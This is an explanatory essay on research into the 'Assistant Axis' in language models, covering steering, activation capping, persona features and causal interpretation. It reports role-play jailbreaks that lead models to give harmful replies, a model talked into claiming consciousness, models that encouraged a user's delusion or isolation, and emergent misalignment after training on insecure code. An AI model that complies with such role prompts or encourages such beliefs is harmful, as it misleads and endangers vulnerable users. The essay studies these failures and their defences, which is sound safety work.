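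A persona may change what other directions mean. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They placed each word on one scale from conservative to liberal and another from bad to good. With no persona, the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end were nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the more conservative words were nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.79.

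Kozlowski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones, using uncontroversial facts and no persona. They then applied it to disputed claims that liberals tend to accept. Its median estimate of the probability that such a claim was true was 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent under the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent under the conservative one. It remained accurate on ordinary facts, and the personas left most of the relations between words intact. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but their results undermine the assumption that a persona only adds a vector to a fixed space, so a step along the axis may not have the same meaning for every character.

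They also found that eight models reorganised their concepts in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much simpler word models, trained separately on liberal and conservative writing, differed from each other in a similar pattern, which correlated with the language models' changes at 0.64. Those word models play no characters and had no post-training, so text alone can produce a structure that recurs across models. This makes the same explanation more credible for role PC1.

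The axis may also measure something different when the model is reading a user's message. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which a user coaxes Qwen 3 32B into claiming to be conscious. In one run, they kept the projection near the Assistant's end, but only while the model was writing. Its replies stayed in character, yet the projections during the user's messages were almost the same as in an ordinary run. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user during those turns. More simply, the projection may depend on the user's words, which were the same in both runs. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covered a single conversation. On either explanation, projections from a user's turn shouldn't count as evidence about the Assistant. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging only over the model's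 replies.

### What recurrence supports

Role PC1 is similar in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, so it is unlikely to be noise or a peculiarity of one model. This supports the weakest claim about a first factor, that the pattern recurs, at least for this list of roles. The results across languages suggest that some of the Assistant Axis is shared between them, but not enough to justify using the English scale in every language.

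A set of separate habits could recur across models as reliably as a single quantity. Developers want a helpful, harmless assistant, and their models learn from texts in which consultants are formal, cautious and relevant. The same habits would then appear together in many models without any one of them, or any underlying factor, causing the rest. A lack of recurrence wouldn't rule out a single cause either, because one model could have a single internal variable that controls how Assistant-like it is, even if no other model shared it.

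Variation between languages is more informative. If one quantity produced the Assistant's formality, caution and refusals, then in a language where the model had less of it, all three should decrease, each in proportion to how strongly it depends on that quantity. If the model refused less in Swahili but was just as formal, refusals and formality would have at least partly separate causes. Yoo and colleagues compared the directions of the axes, but testing this would require measuring each habit separately in each language.

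## Does steering along the axis show that it is a real cause?

No psychologist can raise a person's g by a chosen amount. Schooling raises test scores, but perhaps by improving several separate skills, and nobody has found a treatment that acts on g alone. Researchers can, however, add a vector to a language model's activations and read what the model writes next. This is the largest difference between the two debates, because the correlations fit several explanations of g, while experiments on a model can in principle rule out some explanations of the axis.

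The steering experiments by Lu and colleagues leave little doubt that the direction has effects. It is harder to show that the model uses its position along that direction as a single quantity, because steering could change many separate things at once.

### What a clean intervention requires

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward helped develop, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms. Suppose storms follow 60 percent of low readings but occur on only 20 percent of all days, so a low reading is a useful warning. If someone moves the needle to "low" on randomly chosen days, storms will follow only 20 percent of the time, because the needle doesn't affect the weather.

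The right way to change X is "surgical", meaning that any resulting change in Y must come through X. Woodward gives four conditions. The intervention alone must determine X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X. It must not result from anything that affects Y except through X. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial can break the second condition if patients recover because they believe the pill works, regardless of what it contains.

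Neural networks suit this approach well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers can learn what the parts of a mechanism contribute by altering them piecemeal. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations, in which each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. An intervention replaces one of these equations. The same input and the same intervention always produce the same activations, so nothing else can explain a difference between two runs. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but researchers can average over many replies.)

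A hard intervention replaces a value outright, for example by setting it to zero. Steering is a soft one, because it adds to whatever the model has already computed:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. Strictly speaking, steering breaks Woodward's first condition, because a model playing a ghost and a model playing an editor still differ after the same push. This matters little, because researchers know the size of the change. Steering meets the third condition, because researchers choose α without regard to what the model was about to write. The main problem is the second condition. If v contains a formal tone as well as whatever makes a model the Assistant, the push can affect behaviour through the tone.

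### Pushing models away from the Assistant, and back

Lu and colleagues scaled the Assistant Axis to the typical length of activations at a middle layer, then added it to that layer's activations at every token. They began with 50 roles near the Assistant's end of the axis, which models usually accept while still identifying as an AI. They paired four prompts per role with five questions, such as "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, classified each reply as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice.

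Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on an assigned role completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama was the most likely to abandon the Assistant, and it took on human and nonhuman identities equally often. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often, and Qwen took on human ones more often. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

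A second experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. These told the model to play someone who would willingly help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of character and question from 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of them. When the same kind of question came without an assigned character, the rate was between 0.5 and 4.5 percent.

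Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. Some models refused slightly more often, but models usually still answered and gave harmless advice. Gemma, playing a student who cheats, recommended tutors and better time management. Steering away from the Assistant increased harmful replies only slightly. This asymmetry is not very informative, since a model that already complies 88.5 percent of the time has little room to get worse.

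These experiments are real interventions because they compare replies to the same prompts with and without a push. Another result from Lu and colleagues is correlational. They combined 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions and measured where each reply fell on the axis. They then continued each of the 2,750 conversations with 440 different harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model.

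That correlation accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance, which makes it useful as a warning. But the researchers measured the first reply's position on the axis without setting it. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so it could have influenced both that position and the content of the second reply.

Lu and colleagues also steered base models. They took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions while these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist, consultant or other supportive professional, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious or spiritual purpose.

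This is better evidence for an early origin than the comparison of Gemma's components, because here the base models wrote their own text and steering along the direction changed it in a recognisable way. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and later picks up other associations, such as being an AI.

Steering also changed the personalities described in the completions. Agreeable traits appeared more often in both models' completions, while extraversion and neuroticism appeared less often in Gemma's and openness appeared less often in Llama's. A general factor of personality would raise extraversion and openness along with agreeableness, so steering doesn't seem to move every trait towards its socially desirable end. The evidence is weak, however, because the judge recorded at most three traits per completion, so recording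 agreeable traits more often left less room for others.

### Keeping a model near the Assistant

A constant push affects every reply, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a chosen minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto the axis, where v has length 1. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (0.8, 0.6). If τ is 4, the smaller of 3 − 4 and 0 is −1, so the formula adds v to the activation. The activation becomes (3.8, 1.6), and its projection rises to 4. If τ is 2, the smaller of 3 − 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays the same.

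Capping is closer to a hard intervention than steering is, because every activation below the minimum ends up with the same projection. Lu and colleagues chose this minimum, τ, from the distribution of projections in 912,000 replies. The best value was close to the default Assistant's average, so the cap also adjusts many ordinary Assistant activations. Capping had to act on several layers at once to be useful, and the best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model.

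With these settings, the rate of harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Performance did not drop on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly. Lu and colleagues picked the best settings by comparing results on these same tests, so the reduction in harmful replies may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

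The cap also worked when the researchers replayed longer conversations with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening, and the uncapped model encouraged the belief. The capped model answered more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to withdraw from everyone, while the capped model acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. A random change to a model would be unlikely to improve its responses in this way without damaging its other abilities.

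But much of the harmful behaviour remained after capping. If 65.3 to 88.5 percent of replies are harmful and a cap removes 60 percent of those, 26 to 35 percent of all replies are still harmful. That is several times the highest rate the researchers saw without an assigned character. The cap had raised the projection to about the Assistant's usual level at the capped layers, so the character prompts must also have affected behaviour in some other way, perhaps through the uncapped layers.

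In one of the replayed conversations, a user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. Without the cap, Qwen played the role and helped with unethical requests. With the cap, it still accepted the role, but it refused those requests or suggested legal alternatives. If the axis controlled a single trait of Assistant-likeness, the cap should have changed both behaviors, unless playing the role requires a much smaller departure from the Assistant than helping with harm does.

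### What the first component does when researchers push it

Most of these results concern the difference of means, but Lu and colleagues repeated the main experiments with role PC1. Steering with it had similar effects on role adoption and jailbreaks, but Qwen invented human experiences more often and spoke mystically less often than with the Assistant Axis. It also produced less nonsense at high steering strengths.

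Results from the base models were less consistent. In Gemma, steering along role PC1 increased professional occupations more sharply but made mental health occupations less common. In Llama 3.1 70B the results were ambiguous, as expected, since the model's first component doesn't clearly pick out the Assistant.

Capping along role PC1 reduced harmful replies less than capping along the Assistant Axis in both Qwen and Llama. Benchmark scores also dropped more in this comparison, but Lu and colleagues attribute at least part of that to the faster software they used, which lowered scores by two to three percent even when the other settings were the same.

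Role PC1 and the Assistant Axis are about 45 degrees apart, yet steering along them has similar effects. This may be because they overlap, since a push of 10 units along role PC1 raises the projection on the Assistant Axis by 7.1 units. If the part they share causes most of the change in behaviour, steering along either should produce roughly the same behaviour. The capping results suggest that the rest of the Assistant Axis matters too, perhaps because it includes more of what is specific to the Assistant, such as speaking as an AI.

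### Editing the model's record of its earlier replies

*Where is the Mind?* describes a different kind of intervention. For each token a model processes, every layer stores vectors in what is called the KV cache. The model reuses these vectors when it processes later tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute the earlier conversation. Beckmann and Butlin asked whether the cache also carries the character from one reply to the next.

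Researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually come to claim consciousness. They then changed the stored vectors along the axis by about 15 percent in layers 32 to 47, but only for the tokens of the model's own earlier replies. They left the text itself unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it.

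They also asked twelve questions about experience, safety and the morality of AI, and collected ten answers to each. Another model scored the answers from 0 (entirely the Assistant) to 9 (entirely the character who claimed consciousness). The average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, and the answers shifted on all twelve questions.

Unlike ordinary steering, this edit didn't directly change the activations of the new replies. Both versions of the model also had the same conversation in front of them, so the text couldn't have produced the difference. The model must therefore recover some of its character from the activations it stored earlier, and changing those along the axis is enough to alter the character. This may also help explain why capping a single layer did so little, because a model can retrieve information about its character at many layers.

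The experiment covers one conversation in one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. A score of 2.1 also means that traces of the character survived, either because the edit was too small or because the text itself still suggested the character. The result would mean most alongside an equally large edit in an unrelated direction. If that also broke the spell, any disturbance of the store might be enough to return the model to its default. (The paper refers readers to an online supplement for its further baselines.)

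### Would another direction do the same?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering can't single out one direction. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is roughly αJv, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If J ignores some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

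J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding v₀ makes no difference to the output. Suppose that an output depends only on the first of two numbers. Pushes of (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.20. Anyone who found the second vector first might suppose that its large second number was important.

They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait they computed one vector as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and another as a first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on behaviour always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, which is small. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the first vector also made little difference, on average about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

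The algebra is sound, but the experiments are less convincing. Two directions more than 90 degrees apart will seem equivalent if neither changes behaviour much, so the comparison is informative only where each vector alone steers strongly. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions also usually has little overlap with anything the model uses, so adding one should make little difference. And the argument leaves intact the part of every successful vector that remains after removing the directions that don't affect the output. That part does have an effect, even if nobody has isolated it.

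The lesson for the Assistant Axis is that its exact direction doesn't deserve much weight. Lu and colleagues' capping results show that the axis isn't interchangeable with role PC1, but a third direction might work as well as either or better. Their main steering experiments compare steered models with unsteered ones, and the axis with role PC1, but they don't compare the axis with a random direction of the same length.

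*Many Are My Names* reports experiments that steered Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the size of real features. Between 40 and 72 percent of them, depending on the layer, changed the model's replies consistently enough to pass the paper's test for an effect. A consistent change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector is special. But none of the random directions made characters behave more like the Assistant, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction is unlikely to produce that effect.

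The same paper also controls for the fact that any vector with a positive cosine to an axis will raise the projection on it, whatever else the vector does. The researchers steered the model along 40 randomly chosen features and used the results to predict, from a vector's cosine alone, how far it would move the projection. They counted only movement beyond this prediction as evidence, and some narrative features passed this stricter test.

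A similar control would clarify why steering along role PC1 works. Researchers could build directions of the form 0.71v + 0.70w, where v is the Assistant Axis and w is a random direction perpendicular to it. Each would be at about the same angle to the axis as role PC1. If steering along these mixtures changed role adoption and jailbreaks as much as steering along role PC1 does, role PC1's overlap with the axis would be enough to explain its effects.

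Two further controls would use meaningful directions. The first would be derived from the Assistant's answers in formal and casual styles, to test whether tone alone makes jailbreaks fail. The second would be an axis for a harmless character far from the Assistant, such as a gardener or a poet, to test whether moving a model out of a criminal role reduces harm regardless of which character it moves toward. If the gardener's axis worked as well as the Assistant's, the improvement would come from leaving the criminal role rather than from approaching the Assistant.

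### One push, several changes

Even a direction that outperformed all these controls could be a bundle of separate features. Suppose the Assistant differs from the average character by one unit on each of five features, such as a formal tone and refusal of harmful requests. The difference of means is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and adding it raises all five at once. The model becomes more like the Assistant in all five respects, even though the features have no common cause.

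Total cholesterol is a well-known example of the same problem in medicine. It is the sum of several kinds, including HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which raises the risk of it. The philosophy paper *well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, crediting Spirtes and Scheines, explains that changing the total is therefore an ambiguous manipulation. Two treatments could raise the total equally, one through HDL and the other through LDL, and have opposite effects on the heart.

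A projection is also a weighted sum, so different changes to an activation can raise it by the same amount. With the direction (0.8, 0.6), adding (0.8, 0.6), (1.25, 0) or (0, 1.67) raises the projection by 1. If the first number made a model formal and the second made it refuse harmful requests, adding (1.25, 0) would change only its tone, and adding (0, 1.67) would change only its refusals. Reporting only that the projection rose by 1 would not distinguish these cases. Steering is less ambiguous because it always adds the same vector, but the prompts and conversations that move a model in ordinary use can change the projection in any of these ways.

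Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful replies. Their explanation is that moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits but doesn't determine which traits it takes on. If so, moving away from the Assistant can be a cause of harmful replies, but whether a model gives them also depends on the traits it takes on.

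Interventionists can accept this, because they define the effect of a change relative to the circumstances in which it happens. Researchers could test the idea by steering the angel and the demon the same distance towards the Assistant. If the axis is a lock, harmful replies should fall sharply for the demon and hardly at all for the angel, which gave few to begin with. If the axis controls harm directly, the two effects should be more similar, after allowing for the different starting rates.

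The far end of the axis is harder to reconcile with a single quantity. Steering away from the Assistant makes Qwen claim a human biography, Gemma take on a nonhuman identity, and Llama eventually turn mystical. A single cause could still produce such qualitative changes, as heating turns ice into water and then steam. Strong steering may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, as *Many Are My Names* warns about steering in general. But the differences between models suggest that the far end means little more than "not the Assistant", and that each model replaces the Assistant with something different.

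Steering also lets researchers ask about a model what Borsboom and his co-authors asked about g, namely whether changing one individual's level would make that individual equivalent to another who already had that level. When steered, Qwen's economist claimed a birthplace but kept talking about markets. It had moved along the axis towards quite different characters, but it did not become any of them. Position on the axis may therefore determine how fully a model inhabits a role, while the prompt determines which role it inhabits.

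Several layers had to be capped together, which is equally compatible with one quantity stored redundantly across layers and with many features that different layers compute separately. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses the problem that redundancy creates under the name of overdetermination. If either of two signals is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one will change nothing, and an experimenter will wrongly conclude that the removed signal had no effect.

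The paper also warns that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't necessarily cause the third. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Similarly, steering models away from the Assistant makes them adopt roles more fully, and some roles produce harmful replies, but it doesn't follow that the steering produces harm. Researchers have to measure the effect on harm directly. Lu and colleagues did this and found only a slight increase when they steered models away from the Assistant.

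*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible, more basic explanation for why steering works better for some behaviours than others. Steering adds one fixed vector, and it may fail when that change doesn't match the way a model represents a behaviour. A fixed vector suits a property that increases along a straight line. It would suit the Assistant less well if getting there from the ghost required a different change than getting there from the demon.

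### The proportionality test

A test that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt devised for human traits can help show whether the axis is a real cause. If one factor carries the whole effect of an intervention, each trait should shift in proportion to its loading on that factor. To apply the test to a model, researchers would score several traits in many unsteered replies from different characters and fit one factor to the scores. They would then steer the model along the axis and measure how far each trait moved.

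Suppose that caution, formality and keeping to the task have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives two possible results, with the shifts in standard deviations:

| Trait | Loading | Result A: shift | Shift ÷ loading | Result B: shift | Shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Formality | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Keeping to the task | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

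Result A fits a single pathway, but Result B doesn't, because formality barely moves while the trait with the weakest loading moves a lot. If each shift had a standard error of 0.05, formality would fall short of the predicted 0.30 by five standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. Steering would then be affecting the traits through at least partly separate pathways.

Small pushes would be best because strong ones can distort everything. Testing several strengths would show whether the ratios stay constant. The researchers should also choose the traits before seeing the results, so that they can't drop the ones that don't fit.

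Passing this test would prove less than it seems to, because of how researchers construct the axis. For example, half the replies might come from Assistant-like characters and half from theatrical ones, with the three traits unrelated within each group. Suppose the groups differ by 1.6 standard deviations in caution, 1.2 in formality and 0.8 in keeping to the task. The combined replies would then fit one factor perfectly, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the traits change in step with the activations, steering a model a quarter of the way from the theatrical average to the Assistant-like one would shift them by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which is half of each loading.

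That is exactly Result A, and three separate traits produced it. Steering along a difference of means moves each trait in proportion to the gap between the groups on that trait, and the same gaps produced the loadings. The Assistant Axis could therefore pass the test whether or not a common cause exists. If it failed despite this advantage, that would be evidence against a single pathway.

A fairer test would give the model a new role prompt and hold its projection onto the axis at a fixed value, rather than steer along the axis. Researchers could then see which traits still change. If all the traits depend on one quantity, and the projection measures it, the prompt should no longer change any of them. If the Assistant is a bundle of separate traits, fixing the projection fixes only their weighted total, so caution could still fall if formality rose enough to compensate.

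Capping comes close to this experiment, but it sets only a minimum, and some harmful replies survived it, which suggests that prompts can get around it. Lu and colleagues don't report how several traits shifted relative to their loadings, either when they steered the models or when they capped them. Beckmann and Butlin placed all their answers on one scale, from the Assistant to the character who claimed consciousness, so we can't tell from their scores whether the separate traits moved in proportion. Neither group set out to run the proportionality test, and no published result for the Assistant Axis seems to provide it. Lu and colleagues already have a judge that scores replies for 240 traits, so most of what the test needs exists.

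## Is the Assistant character one dimension, a bundle of features or a region?

The steering experiments do not show whether the Assistant is one quantity inside the model, a set of separate features that usually occur together, or a region of persona space that the model tends to return to.

In psychological terms, one quantity would be a common cause, and a set of features would be a formative index, or a case of mutualism if the features strengthen one another. A region would be a type, in the way that some psychiatric diagnoses aim to pick out a distinct group of people and not the high end of a scale. The three forms predict different responses to a disturbance:

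| | Researchers change one trait directly | A new prompt changes the character | A small push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | The other traits stay the same | All the traits shift in fixed proportions | No prediction |
| Separate features | The other traits stay the same, or follow if the features strengthen one another | The traits can shift in any combination | No prediction |
| Region | The trait drifts back, unless the change was large | The traits switch together from one set of values to another | The model returns |

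A bundle of features can also produce regions. If two features each keep the other switched on, the pair has two stable states, both on and both off, and a mixture soon turns into one or the other. A direction drawn from one of these regions to the other would look like a single dimension.

The best evidence for a single direction is that the default Assistant lies at one end of role PC1 and nowhere near the end of the next nine components, and that capping activations along a similar direction makes harmful replies much rarer. But a character could match the Assistant on role PC1 and differ on everything else. The Assistant's traits also vary between models. When Lu and colleagues compared the default Assistant with their trait vectors, the closest traits included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. They describe the Assistant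 as an "amalgamation" of many character types, which sounds more like a bundle of features.

### Breaking an activation into features

*Many Are My Names* looked for the parts of the Assistant in Gemma 3 4B with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which engineers train to rebuild each activation from a short list of ingredients. It learns a large dictionary of directions, about 65,000 per layer in this case, and describes an activation h as

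h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, each a is a non-negative amount, and b is a constant. Nearly all the amounts are zero. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1.6, 1.2) can be described as 1.6 of the first direction plus 1.2 of the second, or as 2 of the third. The autoencoder tends to use the description with fewer directions. Researchers call a direction together with its amount a feature. Features often have a recognisable meaning, which single coordinates of an activation usually lack.

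The researchers collected 42,500 short replies. In some, the model answered as the default Assistant. In others, it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the rest, it wrote a story about a character. They looked for features that distinguished some of these settings from others and were often active at the boundaries between turns or at the words "you" and "I". They then steered the model with each feature and kept those with a consistent effect. Between 108 and 225 features remained at each of three layers, and fifteen of them brought out some part of the Assistant.

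Four of the fifteen features bring in the Assistant as a speaker. When the researchers strengthened one of these, the model stopped playing its role and discussed how it would play the role instead. Six add a habit, such as comforting the user or asking whether there are any questions, and the character otherwise keeps its own identity. The other five make a character describe itself as an artificial system or, in one case, as a model built by Google. A character can therefore acquire the Assistant's helpfulness without describing itself as an AI, as we would expect if the Assistant is a bundle of features.

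The played characters also kept much of this core, while the characters in stories mostly lacked it. The researchers repeated the study in Llama 3.1 8B, where they also found a feature for immersion. Strengthening it makes the model speak from inside a character, and weakening it makes the model describe the character from outside. The table shows how often each kind of feature was active in Llama:

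| | Default Assistant | Played characters | Requested stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the Assistant's habits and nature (average) | 74% | 56% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Immersion feature | 0% | 99.8 to 100% | 100% |

The immersion feature is the closest thing found so far to a single switch between the Assistant and other characters, but it can't account for the first row. Between the Assistant and the played characters, immersion goes from never active to almost always active, while the Assistant's own features decline by only 18 points. Between the played characters and the stories, the Assistant's features disappear while immersion stays the same. A single quantity couldn't produce both rows if each feature changed in proportion to it. It could if the features had thresholds, so that a small departure from the Assistant switched immersion on and a larger one switched the Assistant's features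 off.

The English teacher and the robot also resembled Gemma's Assistant in different ways. The English teacher shared the most features with it in tone and subject matter, but the features for the Assistant's own habits and nature were most active in the robot. A single score for closeness to the Assistant would not show this difference.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence for a bundle. First, a sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features whatever they represent, just as principal component analysis finds a first component in any data. The researchers assume that the autoencoder divides one underlying feature among two or three dictionary entries. Finding fifteen features therefore doesn't show that the Assistant has fifteen parts, although their different effects do suggest more than one. Second, the comparison with stories is uneven. A user who has only asked for a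 story gives the model little reason to comfort them, so the absence of a comforting feature may reflect the task rather than the kind of character.

### Do single features move the model along an axis?

The same researchers tested some of their features against a direction much like the Assistant Axis. They gave Gemma 40 neutral prompts, once with no system prompt and once with one of the four characters. The difference between the average activations gave them an axis pointing from the Assistant towards the played characters. They then steered with one feature at a time, more gently than before, and measured how far the activations in later layers moved along this axis.

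Their geometry-matched control, the comparison with 40 random features, subtracts the movement predicted by a feature's cosine with the axis. Suppose a cosine of 0.2 predicts a movement of 1 unit. If a feature with that cosine moves the model by 3 units, only the extra 2 count as evidence that later layers process the feature as relevant to who is speaking.

Eleven of the tested features make prose more vivid when strengthened and bring out the Assistant when suppressed. All eleven eventually moved the model in the expected direction, although one first moved it the wrong way in the middle layers. The effects were highly consistent across the 40 prompts, but some were small. At its best layer, each feature exceeded the prediction by 1.0 to 3.7 times the usual scatter of the random features. A value of 1.0 is unremarkable, especially when it comes from the best of many layers.

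Four features that bring out the Assistant when strengthened gave less consistent results. Two of them, which make characters offer help or reassurance, moved the model towards the Assistant, though one did so only in the final layers. The third makes the model discuss what playing its role would be like, and its effect varied unpredictably with how much it was strengthened. The fourth makes characters describe themselves in terms that suggest an AI, yet it moved the model towards the played characters. The researchers attribute this to its overlap with one of the vivid-prose features (cosine 0.48).

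If the axis measured one quantity that makes a model the Assistant, a feature that makes the model sound more like an AI should not move it away from the Assistant end. This can easily happen if the axis is a weighted sum. The feature may add a little AI identity, which raises the score, and a lot of theatrical prose, which lowers it more, and the axis measures only the total. Four features are too few to establish how common such conflicts are, but they show why readings on the axis need to be checked against the model's output.

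### How many dimensions do characters occupy?

A straight direction poorly describes something that lies on a curve. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) studied the shape that characters form in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play about 2,000 characters, 500 of them from literature, and asked each character 40 questions. They averaged the activations at the end of the replies and subtracted the average for the model with no character assigned.

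They then estimated the resulting cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying within the cloud. Their estimates ranged from 15 to 23, depending on the model, layer and method. Principal component analysis of the same activations required 200 to 500 components to capture 99 percent of the variance.

The number of principal components and the intrinsic dimension measure different things. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, but it needs two principal components, because no straight line follows it. Curvature and random noise both raise the number of components needed, while a lower variance threshold reduces it. Points spread evenly through a ruler 30 cm long, 3 cm wide and 0.3 cm thick have three dimensions, but the first component alone captures 99 percent of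 their variance. So the 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues needed for 70 percent of the variance don't contradict an estimate of 15 to 23 intrinsic dimensions. That estimate may be too low, because methods of this kind tend to underestimate when a few thousand points are spread over many dimensions.

Xu and her co-authors also checked whether the curved shape is related to behaviour. They built 10,000 comparisons from the characters' answers to questions about everyday situations, such as seeing a stranger jump a queue. In each comparison, one of two characters behaved much more like a third, and the task was to identify it from the activations. Guessing would be right half the time. Straight-line distance was right 61 to 62 percent of the time, and distance along the surface, which they measured by stepping between neighbouring characters, was right 66 to 68 percent of the time. The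 advantage of surface distance was 11 to 12 percentage points where the surface curved most and only about 1 where it was nearly flat.

Some of this improvement doesn't require a curved surface. In Llama, straight-line distance scored 62.1 percent. Giving more weight to the directions in which characters seldom differ, which is also possible in flat space, raised this to 64.3 percent. The task was also easy, because each comparison set one of the 5 percent most similar characters against one of the 20 percent least similar, yet the best measure chose wrongly about a third of the time.

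Twenty dimensions don't rule out a single direction that adjusts how much the model acts like the Assistant. The Earth's surface has two dimensions, yet latitude alone predicts much of the climate. Curvature is a bigger problem, because steering adds the same vector everywhere. An arrow parallel to the Earth's axis runs along the ground at the equator but points straight up at the North Pole. Similarly, adding a fixed vector could make one character more like the Assistant but give another activations that the model never normally produces.

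Xu and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they steered models to blend pairs of characters. For the pairs with the most curvature between them, Llama's replies scored 0.58 for consistency when the blend followed a straight line and 0.72 when it followed the surface. But they didn't study the Assistant Axis, so nobody knows how much the surface bends between the Assistant and a character such as a ghost.

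The number of dimensions that matter for safety may be much larger than 23. Some alignment researchers conjecture that about a thousand dimensions would describe how all of a model's behaviours depend on one another. That is far more than a single scale from good to evil, but far fewer than the trillions of parameters in the largest models. The researchers hope for this figure but have not measured it. It covers behaviour in general, so it is compatible with 15 to 23 dimensions for the characters a model plays. They also worry that developers who controlled those thousand dimensions might only push bad behaviour into other dimensions.

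### Why would the Assistant's traits go together?

If the Assistant is a bundle, something has to explain why its traits so often appear together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that this happens because post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model can already play, with each training example serving as evidence about who the Assistant is. It predicts that training a model on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

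Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit changes a model's behaviour much more widely. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to talk about harming people. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a model starts out 98 percent confident that the Assistant is conscientious and gives a 2 percent chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 1 percent of programs and a malicious one in 60 percent. After one insecure program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes

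0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.55

As that probability rises, so does the chance of malicious remarks on other subjects, even though the training data contained only code. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would have supplied it equally often and the probability would have stayed at 2 percent. This matches how models behave, since the broad misalignment no longer appeared when researchers added such requests to the same training examples.

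The persona selection model explains why traits are coupled without assuming that a general trait produces them. Formality, caution and refusals could be separate features that the language model adjusts together because they tend to occur together in the people and characters in its training text. But the language model's estimate of who is speaking might itself be a single internal quantity, which would make it a common cause of these traits. The estimate might also work like a choice among a few known characters, which would produce regions. The persona selection model is therefore compatible with one dimension, a bundle of features or a region. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, since the underlying model might have goals of its own.

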